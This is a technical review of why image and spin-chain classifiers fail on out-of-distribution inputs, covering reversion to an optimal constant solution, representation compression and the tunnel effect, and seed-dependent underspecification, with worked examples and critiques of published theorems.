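The OOD score measures how much a test set differs from the training set. It is the average probability with which a simple classifier, trained to distinguish the two sets, correctly assigns test inputs to the test set. A score of 0.5 means that the sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means perfect separation. For images, the classifier was linear and used features from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. For networks that output probabilities, the distance from the OCS was the average KL divergence between each prediction and the OCS. As the OOD score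 rose, predictions moved closer to the OCS, with similar trends across losses, architectures and kinds of distribution shift.

For a classifier with $C$ equally common classes, the OCS is uniform and the distance of a prediction $p$ from it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\text{uniform}) = \log C - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the prediction. Moving towards the OCS is then the same thing as having a higher softmax entropy, which earlier researchers had already observed on unfamiliar inputs. The networks that predict a mean and a variance provide stronger evidence. In examples with MNIST and CIFAR-10, their predicted variance grew towards the OCS as the inputs changed. Outputs that were simply shrinking towards zero would not have behaved this way.

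The OOD score has limits, some of which Kang and colleagues point out. A test set made up of one easily recognised subset of the training data would get a high score even if the network classified it perfectly. Comparing distances from the OCS also requires test sets with similar mixes of labels. Once the simple classifier separates two sets perfectly, the score can't rise further, however much more the inputs change.

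To enlarge the shift in the Amazon reviews data, Kang and colleagues kept only the changed reviews that were misclassified. Incorrect predictions usually have lower confidence even on inputs from the training distribution, so this selection alone could make the predictions look closer to the OCS.

### The low-rank theorem

Kang and colleagues also present a theorem about why features shrink. It concerns a ReLU network $f$ with $L$ layers and no biases, trained to separate two classes with labels $y=\pm1$ on inputs of length at most 1. The network is trained on an exponential loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. The theorem also assumes that a shallower and narrower network can fit the training data.

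Under these conditions, earlier work links training to the problem of finding the smallest weights that still classify every training example with a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_W \; \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W_i\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n f(x_n)\ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } n .$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values of $W$. The earlier work guarantees only that gradient flow approaches a stationary point of this problem, but the proof assumes that gradient flow reaches the global minimum.

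According to the theorem, each layer then has one dominant direction. If, in any layer, the representations of OOD inputs have an average component of at most $\epsilon$ along that direction, the final output satisfies, up to constant factors,

$$\mathbb E\,|f(x)| \;\lesssim\; C_0\Big(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\tfrac{L+1}{L}}\Big),$$

where $C_0$ is an upper limit on the product of the layers' largest singular values and $C_2$ is another constant.

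As printed, this bound tends to $C_0(\epsilon+1)$ as $L$ grows, so it does not show that outputs become small. It is weaker than the bound $|f(x)|\le C_0$, which holds for every input of length at most 1, familiar or not, because no layer can stretch a vector by more than its largest singular value.

The argument for a single dominant direction also has a gap. A matrix has only one nonzero singular value exactly when its Frobenius norm equals its largest singular value. The proof shows that the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the largest singular value, averaged over the layers, is at most roughly $\sqrt2$ in very deep networks. A matrix with two equal nonzero singular values and no others has exactly that ratio. The next step absorbs the $\sqrt2$ into a constant raised to the power $1/L$, which tends to 1 as depth increases, but the $\sqrt2$ does not depend on depth. The argument therefore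 supports about two strong directions per layer. Two are expected with two classes, because a ReLU layer outputs only non-negative numbers and needs separate channels for positive and negative answers.

Having only a few strong directions could still make changed inputs lose most of their signal, but the support for this comes from the measurements. A second result shows that in a network whose only bias is in the final layer, this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary. The default label is then the class with more of those examples, which matches the OCS only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

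### From a shrinking signal to a single label

The label depends on the sign of $f(x)$, so even a correct proof that $|f(x)|$ becomes small would not show that accuracy falls. Similarly, multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. Shrinkage causes errors only when another term, such as the biases, does not shrink with it.

Suppose the input signal adds $+10$ to the difference between the two class scores for inputs of the first class and $-10$ for inputs of the second, while constant terms add 0.4 for both. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the signal remains, the differences are $10\alpha+0.4$ and $-10\alpha+0.4$. A difference of $d$ gives the first class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The OCS would give a constant of about 0.4 if 60% of the training examples belonged to the first class, since $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.405$.

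| Signal remaining | Difference, first-class input | Difference, second-class input | Predicted labels and their probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.4 | −9.6 | first (>0.99), second (>0.99) |
| 10% | 1.4 | −0.6 | first (0.80), second (0.65) |
| 5% | 0.9 | −0.1 | first (0.71), second (0.52) |
| 3% | 0.7 | 0.1 | first (0.67), first (0.52) |
| 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 | first (0.60), first (0.60) |

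Labels stay correct until only 4% of the signal remains, and then every input gets the first label. The classes are still distinct at 3%, because 0.7 and 0.1 still differ, so subtracting the constant would restore perfect accuracy. Researchers could test a real network the same way by refitting only the classifier's constants on changed inputs. A large improvement in accuracy would mean that the class information had survived.

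The example also implies low confidence. As long as both classes receive the same label, no prediction can have a probability above 0.69, and no wrong prediction can reach 0.60. A two-class network could make errors at 99% confidence in this way only if the constants favoured one class by more than $\log 99\approx4.6$, which corresponds to the OCS when 99% of the training data is in that class. Confident errors on balanced data therefore need another explanation. For example, Pearce and colleagues' network confidently labelled digits as ankle boots, and the digits' activation vectors had not shrunk.

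Low confidence is only weak evidence that the signal has shrunk, because inputs that fall between two classes would also lower confidence. Yin and Ong's networks became less confident under strong hopping disorder, which fits either explanation. Measuring the length of the weighted signal would help to distinguish the two.

### Inputs that strengthen the signal

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions move away from the OCS. The first uses adversarial digits, made by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss. The simple classifier could distinguish them from ordinary digits, but the network's predictions were further from the OCS on adversarial digits than on ordinary ones, and the adversarial digits' representations were longer in every layer. This is probably because the pixel changes align the representations with the network's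 weights.

The second case concerns networks that predict age from a photograph of a face. Gaussian blur reduced the norm of the representations in an internal layer and brought predictions closer to the OCS, while impulse noise increased the norm and moved predictions further away. The networks predicted higher ages for noisier photographs, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

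This case suggests that removing the patterns a network responds to weakens its signal, while adding such patterns can strengthen it. A strengthened signal can also lead the network to give many inputs the same label, as when noisy photographs resemble frogs to it, but with high confidence.

The distinction suggests a test of why the failing spin-chain network tends to predict "topological". If its filters respond to scattered bright spots, disordered chains should produce a large signal for that class and confident errors. If disorder moves the representations out of the strong directions, the signal should be small and the classifier's constants should be higher for "topological". The training set was evenly split between the phases, so the OCS itself would score them equally. Recording the two parts of the class scores separately, $\langle w_c,h(x)\rangle$ and $b_c$, would show which explanation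 is right.

### Making "abstain" the default

If networks revert to a known default, their designers can make that default safe. Kang and colleagues tested this with selective classification, in which a system may decline to answer. The reward was 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained networks to predict each action's reward by minimising squared error, then chose the action with the highest predicted reward.

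With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is

$$\tfrac1{10}(1)+\tfrac9{10}(-4)=-3.5,$$

compared with 0 for abstaining. The OCS therefore favours abstaining by a wide margin. Suppose the predicted reward for the correct class falls in a straight line from 1 to $-3.5$ as the signal shrinks. With a fraction $\alpha$ remaining, it equals $-3.5+4.5\alpha$, which is negative once less than 78% of the signal is left. The system would start to abstain long before it reached the few per cent at which labels failed in the earlier example.

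On CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the inputs moved further from the training data. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label in their training. Both earned similar rewards on familiar inputs, but the reward-predicting networks outperformed the classifiers by more as the shift grew.

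The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline because it had no rule for abstaining when its confidence was low. With these rewards, answering has a positive expected reward only if the probability $p$ of being correct satisfies $p-4(1-p)>0$, or $p>0.8$. A third system applied a confidence threshold to a classifier after adjusting its probabilities on the changed data, and served as an upper limit on performance. A fairer comparison would use a threshold of 0.8 without that adjustment. Kang and colleagues say that they aimed to show how the default affects decisions, and that better methods of selective classification probably exist.

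The gain also comes from avoiding penalties, so the test is evidence about safer decisions and not about better OOD generalisation.

### Nullspace occupancy

A related account of failure appeared a year earlier at the same conference. Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t forget the nullspace!*, attribute some OOD errors to representations that lie in the nullspace of the features learned in training. The nullspace of a matrix $W$ is the set of vectors $n$ for which $Wn=0$. If a representation is the sum of a part $r$ outside the nullspace and a part $n$ inside it, then

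$$W(r+n)=Wr,$$

and everything in $n$ is lost. In the mechanism of Kang and colleagues, the weak directions play a similar role, although they reduce the signal without removing it completely.

Idnani and colleagues found this kind of failure in networks trained on rotated digits, on wildlife photographs from different camera locations, and on several collections that mix photographs with drawings or other styles. They then projected intermediate representations onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy. In their abstract, they report "consistent improvements" in performance on changed inputs but give no numbers.

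The improvement from projection suggests that some directions harm classification, but it doesn't confirm that a missing signal causes the errors. Removing a component $n$ that lies exactly in the nullspace of $W$ cannot change the output, since $W(r+n) = Wr$. If the projection changed any predictions, it must have removed components that did affect later layers. Those components may have interfered with classification, perhaps by carrying information about background or style. Projection also would not restore a signal that had already shrunk to 3%.

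*Quantifying Overfitting* (2023) describes Idnani and colleagues' remedy differently, as a form of gradient descent that adjusts the weights to reduce nullspace occupancy. Adjusting the weights could make later layers respond to more of each changed input, so an improvement from that method would be better evidence that lost signal matters.

### Feature length in other studies

Studies often find that unfamiliar inputs produce shorter features, but this has more than one possible cause. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, found it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. They attribute it to training, which pushes the class means far apart, and so requires long representations, but does not push unfamiliar images outwards. A detector based on both angle and length already reached an AUROC of 94.4%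 by epoch 50, compared with 91.3% for softmax confidence.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which reports that natural OOD images, such as those in the NINCO test set, tend to have longer features than ImageNet images. Unfamiliar inputs therefore can't be assumed to have short features in general. The models it examines include vision transformers, so the pattern may differ in convolutional networks. Both results can also be true of the same network, because Kang and colleagues measured length after multiplication by the weights, and a representation can be longer overall but have a smaller component along the strong directions of the weights.

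*Mahalanobis++* also shows that artificially halving the length of OOD features made a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance classify all of the OOD inputs as in-distribution. Such a detector could therefore miss inputs whose signal has weakened, although the classifier's low confidence might still reveal them.

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) also supports the idea that unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in directions that barely affect the output. It splits activations into a component that contributes most to the classifier's output and one that contributes least, and finds that the one that contributes least is better at distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. This matches the projection measurements of Kang and colleagues, but it doesn't imply that unfamiliar inputs lose signal in the directions that affect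 the output most. *BootOOD* (2025) trains networks to give artificial OOD features a smaller length, so its results don't show how often features shrink without such training.

A shift can even leave the output unaffected. *Beyond the Class Subspace* argues that training on data from a single domain suppresses the directions that carry information about domain shift, which makes scores based on the output less sensitive to it. Such a shift does not necessarily reduce accuracy, because losing alignment does harm only when the class signal shrinks or changes.

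*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) provides evidence that the disturbance grows with depth for changed inputs that still belong to known classes. It measures how far test representations deviate from the training data at each layer. Inputs from groups that were rare in training deviated more than inputs from common groups, particularly in the deeper layers. This agrees with Kang and colleagues about where the change occurs, but it doesn't show that the representations shrink, because a representation that becomes longer would also deviate.

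A network's default state may also be a pattern of active units rather than a vector near zero. In *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues (2024) found that each network responds to image regions with little information, such as backgrounds, with one fixed pattern in which few units are active. The pattern appears abruptly at intermediate depths. Biases could create such a pattern, because a ReLU layer that receives no signal outputs $\sigma(b)$, in which only units with positive biases are active. If changed inputs of all classes produced this pattern, their representations would merge at a point that need not lie in any class cluster.

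*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit limit on reversion to the OCS. It accepts the result for networks with high-dimensional inputs and bounded or normalised outputs, but shows that small regression networks without these properties behave differently. In one experiment, a network with 64 hidden units was trained to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between $-3$ and 3. At $x=200$, it returned about 1,100. The correct answer is 40,000 and the OCS is about 3, so the prediction was much too low but had still moved far from the OCS.

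Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to the bounds on softmax outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs. The first two can't explain it alone. Softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but a growing difference between class scores pushes them towards 0 or 1 rather than towards the class shares, and Kang and colleagues found shrinking features in networks without normalisation. High dimension is the more plausible reason, because a changed input can differ from the training data in many directions without increasing the signal. A single input number can only move away from the data by getting larger or smaller, and a ReLU unit's response then eventually grows linearly or stays at zero.

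## Compression of representations in later layers

A classifier needs only the differences between its training classes, and its later layers tend to discard other variation. If the discarded variation includes whatever would identify the class of a changed input, no later layer can recover it. This compression differs from the mechanism that Kang and colleagues propose, in which a changed input loses its influence on the output because its signal shrinks.

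### Why training removes variation

The usual training losses favour representations that vary little within a class. Hold the classifier fixed, and let $\ell_c(h)$ be the loss on an example of class $c$ with representation $h$ in the penultimate layer. For both cross-entropy and squared error this function is convex, so the loss at an average point is never greater than the average of the losses. If $\mu_c$ is the mean of the $n_c$ training representations of class $c$, then

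$$\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\ell_c(h_{i,c}) \;\ge\; \ell_c(\mu_c).$$

Moving every training example's representation onto its class mean never raises the training loss and usually lowers it. Variation in directions that the classifier ignores does not affect the loss. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can still remove that variation, because the network needs weights to produce it.

Neural collapse is the end point of this process. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and resistance to adversarial changes improved while the training representations were collapsing. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data accompanies worse performance on ordinary test data and on new tasks. It also describes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 whose representations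 of test images do not collapse. Collapse on training images is therefore a poor guide to how the network represents clean test images, and a worse one for corrupted images.

### Collapse before the last layer

The inequality applies only to the penultimate layer, because the loss is generally not a convex function of earlier representations. Collapse in earlier layers has to be studied by experiment. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) trained a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 (a plain stack of convolutional layers) and a ResNet18 on five image datasets. They passed the training images through each network and measured collapse at every layer.

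Some collapse appeared in most layers, and it usually became stronger with depth. The angles between class means kept widening through the whole network. Variation within classes, relative to the distances between class means, fell steadily in the shallower layers and then levelled off, so most of the grouping of images by class happened in those layers. In networks trained on CIFAR-100, however, within-class variation did not fall significantly during training.

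*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest layers are usually closer to collapse than intermediate ones but don't reach it exactly.

The depth a network needed also varied by dataset. On MNIST and on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), assigning each training image to the nearest class mean in a fairly shallow layer gave the same labels as the whole network. On CIFAR-100, this was true only in the final layers.

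### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found a clearer division between early and late layers. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger dataset with ten classes. They then fitted a linear probe to each layer. If $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $A$ the network's final accuracy, the tunnel begins at

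$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : A_\ell \ge 0.95\,A\}.$$

The layers before this point, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The layers after it, called the tunnel, add little accuracy. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel begins at layer 7 of 19 with either the 95% or the 98% threshold. In a ResNet-34, it begins at layer 20 with the 95% threshold and at layer 29 with the 98% threshold, so the boundary is much less distinct.

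To measure compression, Masarczyk and colleagues computed the numerical rank of each layer's representations, which is the number of directions with non-negligible variance:

$$r_\ell = \#\{k : \lambda_k > 10^{-3}\lambda_1\}.$$

Here $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the covariance matrix, in descending order. If each of $C$ classes collapsed to a point, the points would span at most $C-1$ dimensions. In the fully connected network and the VGG-19, the rank fell inside the tunnel to about the number of classes. In the ResNet-34, it stayed higher and rose sharply at layer 29 before falling.

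In the VGG-19, clusters contracted inside the tunnel while their centres moved apart. This seems to contradict the finding by Parker and colleagues that within-class variation levels off in deeper layers. One possible reason is that their VGG11 has only eight convolutional layers, about as many as the VGG-19 has before its tunnel begins, so it may hardly have a tunnel.

Low rank appears long before neural collapse. In the VGG-19's deeper layers, the rank dropped to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps. The weights of these layers changed relatively little afterwards, but resetting them to their initial values reduced accuracy considerably.

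Masarczyk and colleagues tested the effect on unfamiliar data by training networks on CIFAR-10 and then fitting new probes to images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and declined inside it, as did the rank of the representations. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and their probe accuracy began to decline at an earlier layer.

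Another of their experiments measures how much the tunnel discards. They trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. After the second round, a new classifier for the first five classes reached 74.4% accuracy on the extractor's output. When the same images also passed through the tunnel saved from the first round, a new classifier reached only 56.1%.

These experiments test transfer to other classes, so they are only indirect evidence about OOD generalisation. Training a network to recognise cats favours keeping the features that identify a cat, but not those that distinguish two kinds of flower.

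### Networks without a tunnel

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used 10,584 linear probes to test how general the tunnel effect is. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and evaluated each on eight other datasets. They also probed eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

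They used OOD accuracy, rather than accuracy on the training task, to locate the tunnel. If the highest OOD probe accuracy at any layer is $a_m$ and the accuracy at the penultimate layer is $a_p$, the percentage retained is $100\,a_p/a_m$. The two measures can place the start of the tunnel at different layers. In a 17-layer VGG trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels, OOD accuracy began to fall at layer 9, but accuracy on the training task did not reach 95% of its final value until layer 14.

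Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% of their best OOD accuracy, 13 retained 80% to 90%, 8 retained 90% to 95%, and 4 retained at least 95%. Most of the eight widely used networks had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. Several features of the training and design made a clear difference:

| Comparison | OOD accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Training without or with random cropping and flipping | 64.3% or 78.4% |
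| VGG with 17 or 11 layers | 69.4% or 89.2% |
| VGG with pooling in all five stages or only the last three | 64.9% or 84.4% |

Spreading a fixed training set of 10,000 images over more classes greatly reduced the tunnel effect. Adding images per class had relatively little influence. Harun and colleagues conclude that the extractor lengthens as the training data become more diverse, until no tunnel remains.

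Raising the resolution from 32 to 224 pixels had only a small effect on the share retained, but a large effect on the product of above-chance accuracy on the training data and above-chance accuracy on OOD data. Higher resolution therefore seems to improve the representations generally, as well as reduce the loss in later layers.

### A three-layer network with two classes

Several properties of Cybiński and colleagues' spin-chain data strengthen a tunnel. The data have only two classes, the inputs are about 50 pixels wide, and the training data have very little diversity because a regular chain depends only on $v/w$.

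The spin-chain network is unlikely to form a tunnel. VGG-19 used seven layers to separate ten classes before its tunnel began, whereas the spin-chain network has only three convolutional layers. It also has roughly one parameter per training example, compared with about 75 in the 11-layer VGG of Harun and colleagues. Any compression would probably have to happen in the same layers that learn to distinguish the phases.

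In the published PCA plots, clean chains form two well-separated clusters in the successful network, as compression would produce, but not in the failing one. The plots therefore don't suggest that stronger compression caused the failure. The tunnel effect would lead us to expect the opposite pattern, although this comparison covers only two networks.

All 100 networks shared the same data and design, so the number of classes, the resolution and the depth cannot explain why 5 succeeded and 95 failed. These factors could make failure common, but something that varies with the starting weights must determine which networks fail.

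Global average pooling complicates any test, because it discards the positions of features whatever the network has learned. One control would be to fit probes to disordered chains before and after pooling, in both trained and untrained copies of the network. Information lost in both copies would be due to the network's design, and any additional loss in the trained copy would be due to training.

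### Softmax temperature and rank

If compression causes poor OOD performance, changing the amount of compression should change performance. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, did this through the softmax function, which turns class scores $e_1,\dots,e_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(e_c/T)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1. Training at a higher temperature makes the initial probabilities nearly equal, so the loss on each example starts close to $\ln C$. To reduce this loss, the network has to make its class scores much larger.

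Scores grow fastest when the strongest direction of one layer's output lines up with the strongest direction of the next layer's weights, because the gains then multiply. Suppose each layer doubles the representation along one direction and leaves another unchanged. After five layers, ignoring nonlinearities, the first component has grown 32-fold and its variance 1,024-fold. If the two components started with equal variance, the second falls below the threshold of one thousandth and no longer counts towards the rank.

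In Masarczyk and colleagues' experiments, only a few directions became aligned early in training, and the rank of the representations fell. It then tends to stay low, because the rank of a layer's weight gradient can't exceed the rank of the representations entering that layer. Kang and colleagues' low-rank theorem, by contrast, is about weights.

The table shows the rank of the class scores and the normalised drop in OOD probe accuracy from the best layer to the last.

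| Training data and network | Rank, normal | Rank, high temperature | OOD drop, normal | OOD drop, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 9 | 9 | 64% | 64% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 73 | 45 | 58% | 53% |

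Raising the temperature made the ResNets lose much more OOD accuracy in later layers. Only the temperature changed, not the architecture or data, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison between different designs. The VGG-19s' representations were already compressed at the normal temperature, which Masarczyk and colleagues attribute to the models' smaller initial class scores.

The rank of the class scores does not reliably track the OOD drop. In the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank stayed at 9 while the OOD drop nearly doubled, and in the VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-100, the rank fell while the OOD drop shrank slightly. The drop may come from compression in earlier layers, which this rank doesn't measure. The rank is even less useful for a two-class network like the spin-chain classifier, because only the difference between the two scores affects the probabilities.

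A higher temperature also improved detection. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the NECO score's AUROC for recognising CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar rose from 77.8% to 87.5%. Compression can therefore make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect while removing the features needed to classify them. *Data representations in non-stationary optimization* (Masarczyk, 2025) presents the softmax work as a search for the origins of the tunnel effect. The softmax work, like the tunnel study, measures OOD accuracy with new probes on other datasets, so it shares the limitation about new classes.

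### Lost information or a misplaced boundary

Uselis and Oh, in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, come closer to testing whether networks preserve the class of a changed input. Their test inputs belong to the same classes as the training data. They froze published networks and fitted a linear classifier to each layer, using either the original training data ("zero-shot") or labelled data from the changed distribution ("few-shot").

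One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. Most training images pair a bird with its usual background, so a network can learn to rely on the background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the classifier handles worst. For a ResNet50, the results were:

| Data used to fit the classifier | One layer earlier | Penultimate layer |
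|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 86.7% | 79.4% |
| Labelled images from the changed distribution | 94.0% | 93.9% |

With labels from the changed distribution, the two layers give nearly the same accuracy, so the penultimate layer retains almost all the linearly readable information about the birds that was available one layer earlier. With the original training images, the penultimate layer reaches only 79.4% accuracy, mainly because the boundary is misplaced. A different boundary in the same layer adds 14.5 percentage points. Changing the boundary one layer earlier adds only 7.3 points, so the boundary learned from training images transfers better there.

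Compression could contribute to the misplaced boundary without destroying information. If the penultimate layer draws the few training images with unusual backgrounds tightly into their class clusters, many boundaries classify the training data perfectly, so the training images give little indication of which will work for new birds with unusual backgrounds. Uselis and Oh similarly suggest that the last layer may be too specialised because the network has memorised the rare examples.

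The "few-shot" figures in the table used the whole labelled validation set. When Uselis and Oh used at most 3% of those labels, the best earlier layer outperformed the penultimate layer by 5.7 points on Waterbirds. The later layer retains the information, but a classifier seems to need more examples to use it. The "zero-shot" method also depends on some OOD labels, because it selects the best layer using held-out data from the changed distribution.

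Other datasets do show a loss of information. Even with the full set of OOD labels, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the penultimate layer by 16.8 points on coloured digits, 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Nonlinear probes gave similar results, which suggests that information was lost and not just converted to a form that linear probes miss. For vision transformers, the differences ranged from $-0.2$ to 1.3 points.

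The 6.3-point gap on corrupted CIFAR-10 is the most relevant evidence here for the depth account, because the images still belong to the training classes and the classifiers were free to find a new boundary. It also suggests that the loss of class structure is only partial. If the penultimate layer had merged all ten classes, a classifier there would score about 10%, and the best earlier layer would score only about 16%, which is implausibly low. Partial loss is compatible with poor OOD accuracy, but not with the complete merging of classes that the spin-chain plots seem to show at strong disorder.

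### Later layers in transformers

Recent work on transformers supports the link between depth and distribution shift. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov et al., 2026) fitted probes to a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 datasets. The further a dataset was from the original training data, the worse the final layers did relative to intermediate ones. After further training on a given dataset, the network's final layers became the best for that dataset, so depth itself is not the problem.

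Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) extended the work to more than 144,000 probe evaluations of vision and language models in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. In one experiment, they fitted classifiers to clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As corruption became more severe, the best classifiers were those that used representations from earlier layers, and their advantage over the standard final-layer output grew.

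The size of that advantage is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best location using test accuracy. Depth was also only part of the explanation. Across the vision models, the best location was most often inside a block, after the activation function of its feedforward network, and this was frequently the last block. A poor result at a network's final output therefore doesn't mean that the whole last block has lost the information.

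### Why inputs might settle at one class

Compression can explain why distinctions disappear, but not why changed inputs end up in one particular class. Full neural collapse gives no class an advantage because, as Papyan and colleagues point out, the regions of representation space that the classifier assigns to different classes all have the same shape and size.

In the earlier two-class example, the class means were at $(4,0)$ and $(-4,0)$, and all changed inputs fell near $(1,9)$. Suppose the later layers discard the second coordinate, which doesn't help to distinguish the training classes. The changed inputs move to about $(1,0)$, and their distance from the first class mean shrinks from about 9.5 to 3. If the layers also pull each point towards the nearest class mean, the inputs end up in the first cluster, and compression has turned single-class prediction into single-class mapping.

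But the inputs moved to the first class only because their first coordinate was already positive. If they had started near $(-1,9)$, the same layers would have moved them to the second class. And if the two true classes had started near $(1,9)$ and $(-1,9)$, compression would have helped by sending each to its own cluster. For all the inputs to end up in one class, something else must first push them to the same side of the boundary. This push could come from the network's constant terms or from a pattern that the corruption adds to every image, such as the speckled texture that may make noisy photographs resemble frogs.

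Experiments that swap tunnels between networks give conflicting evidence about which layers determine the cluster an input joins. In the 2023 study by Masarczyk and colleagues, a VGG-19 was trained in two rounds of five classes each. Swapping the tunnels saved after each round hardly affected accuracy on the first five classes, which went from 92.0% to 92.5%. This suggests that the extractor determines the cluster and the tunnel contracts whatever it receives. But when Harun and colleagues made a similar swap in a ResNet-18 with two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy on the first set fell from 64.0% to 37.6% for low-resolution images. The later layers of that network must have learned something specific to their classes.

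Researchers could more directly find where the error arises by recording, at each layer, which clean class mean is nearest to each changed input. If most inputs of every true class are already nearest to the same mean where the tunnel begins, the later layers only complete an earlier shift. If the nearest means still match the true classes there but not in later layers, the later layers cause the error.

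## Why identically trained networks rely on different features

All 100 spin-chain networks trained by Cybiński and colleagues learned to classify regular chains, so the 5 that generalised must have succeeded because of their random starting weights. These weights could influence whether a network relies on the edge states or on other signals that also indicate the phase in regular chains but become misleading with disorder.

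### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic. If $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ the average number of days that a person stays infectious, the number of infections at first grows as

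$$I(t) \approx I(0)\,e^{(\beta - 1/D)\,t},$$

so early case counts determine only $\beta - 1/D$. The values $\beta=0.3$, $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$, $D=2$ both give 0.2 and fit the early data equally well. In the standard epidemic model, however, the first pair leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once and the second to a peak of about 5%. Which pair a fitting program returns depends on where its search starts.

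D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which a misleading feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. Every well-trained network would then use that feature and fail in much the same way. Large differences between identically trained networks are instead a sign of underspecification. Five networks succeeded on the spin chain, so the training data did not force the others to fail.

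The random seed does affect image classifiers, but often only modestly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on clean images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Even on the pixelated images, the variation between networks was small compared with the 56-point drop in average accuracy, so most of the failure was common to all 50 networks.

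Part of any spread between seeds is noise, because a finite test set happens to suit some networks better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, estimates the true variance as

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_S$ is a network's error rate on the $n$ test examples and $\mathrm{err}_i$ is 1 if it misclassifies example $i$ and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the variance that independent errors would produce. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the corrected standard deviation was only 0.034 points on ordinary images but 0.257 points on sketches. Jordan leaves the reason for the increase open.

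The differences can be much larger in other tasks. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar data. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored from 0% to 66.2%.

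Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, is a similar case in vision. Networks must recognise tumours in images from a hospital that was absent from training. In *WILDS* (2020), accuracy on that hospital's images had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten seeds, and neither the training nor the validation data gave a reliable way to pick the networks that would do well on them. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on the new one. The seed can't explain all of this variation, because the comparison includes different architectures and the variation persisted after averaging ten runs of each.

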